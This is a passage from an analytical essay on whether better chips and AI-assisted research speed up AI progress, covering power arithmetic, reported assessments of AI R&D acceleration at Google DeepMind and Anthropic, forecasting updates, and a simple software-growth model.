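The gain in a site's computing power also depends on whether the new chip is faster or uses less power. Suppose each old chip draws 500 watts and its share of the servers, switches and cooling draws another 500. If the new chip is 1.4 times as fast at the same power, the site's computing power rises by 40%. If it has the same speed but draws only 357 watts, its performance per watt is also 1.4 times as high, but each chip and its equipment still need 857 watts. The site can then run only 17% more chips, so its computing power rises by 17%, and the company has to buy the extra chips.

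When factory capacity limits chip supply, performance per square millimetre of silicon matters more than performance per watt. A search that scores designs only by performance per watt of thermal design power (Perf/TDP) could then select the wrong design.

### Evidence from late 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to give two different accounts of its progress within two months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

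Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which fits the October finding that parts of the work are becoming automatic. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a faster release schedule doesn't prove that the research is faster. The October finding is better evidence about the overall pace because it comes from a formal assessment rather than an interview. Neither account attributes the progress to AI-designed chips.

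The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October. Its staff examined internal performance data, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the main results:

- Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
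- AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.
- Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

If better chips had driven the acceleration, training compute should have grown faster too. METR is confident that compute didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration, so most of it must have come from software and how researchers work.

The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. More generally, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues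 (2026) of METR found that the skills that matter in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with the long delays in chip development, because one pass through the hardware loop takes more than a year. The chips that researchers will use in 2027 are already in data centres, in production or close to it.

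The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. From METR's figures, they calculate that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches METR's 80% on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

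These forecasts are based on software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also used AI companies' revenue. Their model includes computing power as part of "effective compute", which combines it with software improvements. But a loop through new chip designs would be too slow to bring the date forward to 2027. If engineers started designing a chip in December 2026 and finished in nine months, the time OpenAI gives for Jalapeño, and manufacture and installation took another 12 months, the chips would be installed in September 2028.

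### How slow chips could amplify fast software

Software research needs computing power for its experiments, and AI researchers also need it to run at all. Better chips therefore speed up software research, even if AI had no part in designing them. The research model can show by how much:

growth rate of S = c × (S × C)^λ ÷ S^β

S is the quality of the software and C is the available computing power. Their product measures how much research the AI can do, since better software gets more out of each chip. If C is fixed, software progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1, as in the chip model. If r is below 1 but C keeps growing, software settles into steady growth:

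growth rate of S = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth rate of C

When r is 0.5, software improves as fast as computing power. When r is 0.8, it improves four times as fast as computing power, because each chip improvement sets off a long series of software improvements. The table applies this to the likely case above, in which search adds 10% to every chip generation. It assumes a fixed electricity supply, so only better chips add computing power.

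| r for software | Software growth with ordinary chip progress (1.40× a year) | Software growth with search (1.47× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40× a year | 1.47× a year |
| 0.8 | 3.8× a year | 4.6× a year |
| Above 1 | Accelerates | Accelerates sooner |

Design gains therefore matter most when software research can almost sustain itself. If r is well below 1, a 10% better chip adds little. If r is above 1, software accelerates without better chips, and may do so before a new chip design can be manufactured.

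The value of r for AI software is uncertain, and METR's results don't determine it. A twofold speed-up shows that AI is helping now, but not how quickly the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. The steady rates in the table would also take years to reach, because software first has to catch up with each change in computing power. In every row, ordinary chip generations supply most of the growth in computing power, and search only raises the annual growth factor from 1.40 to 1.47.
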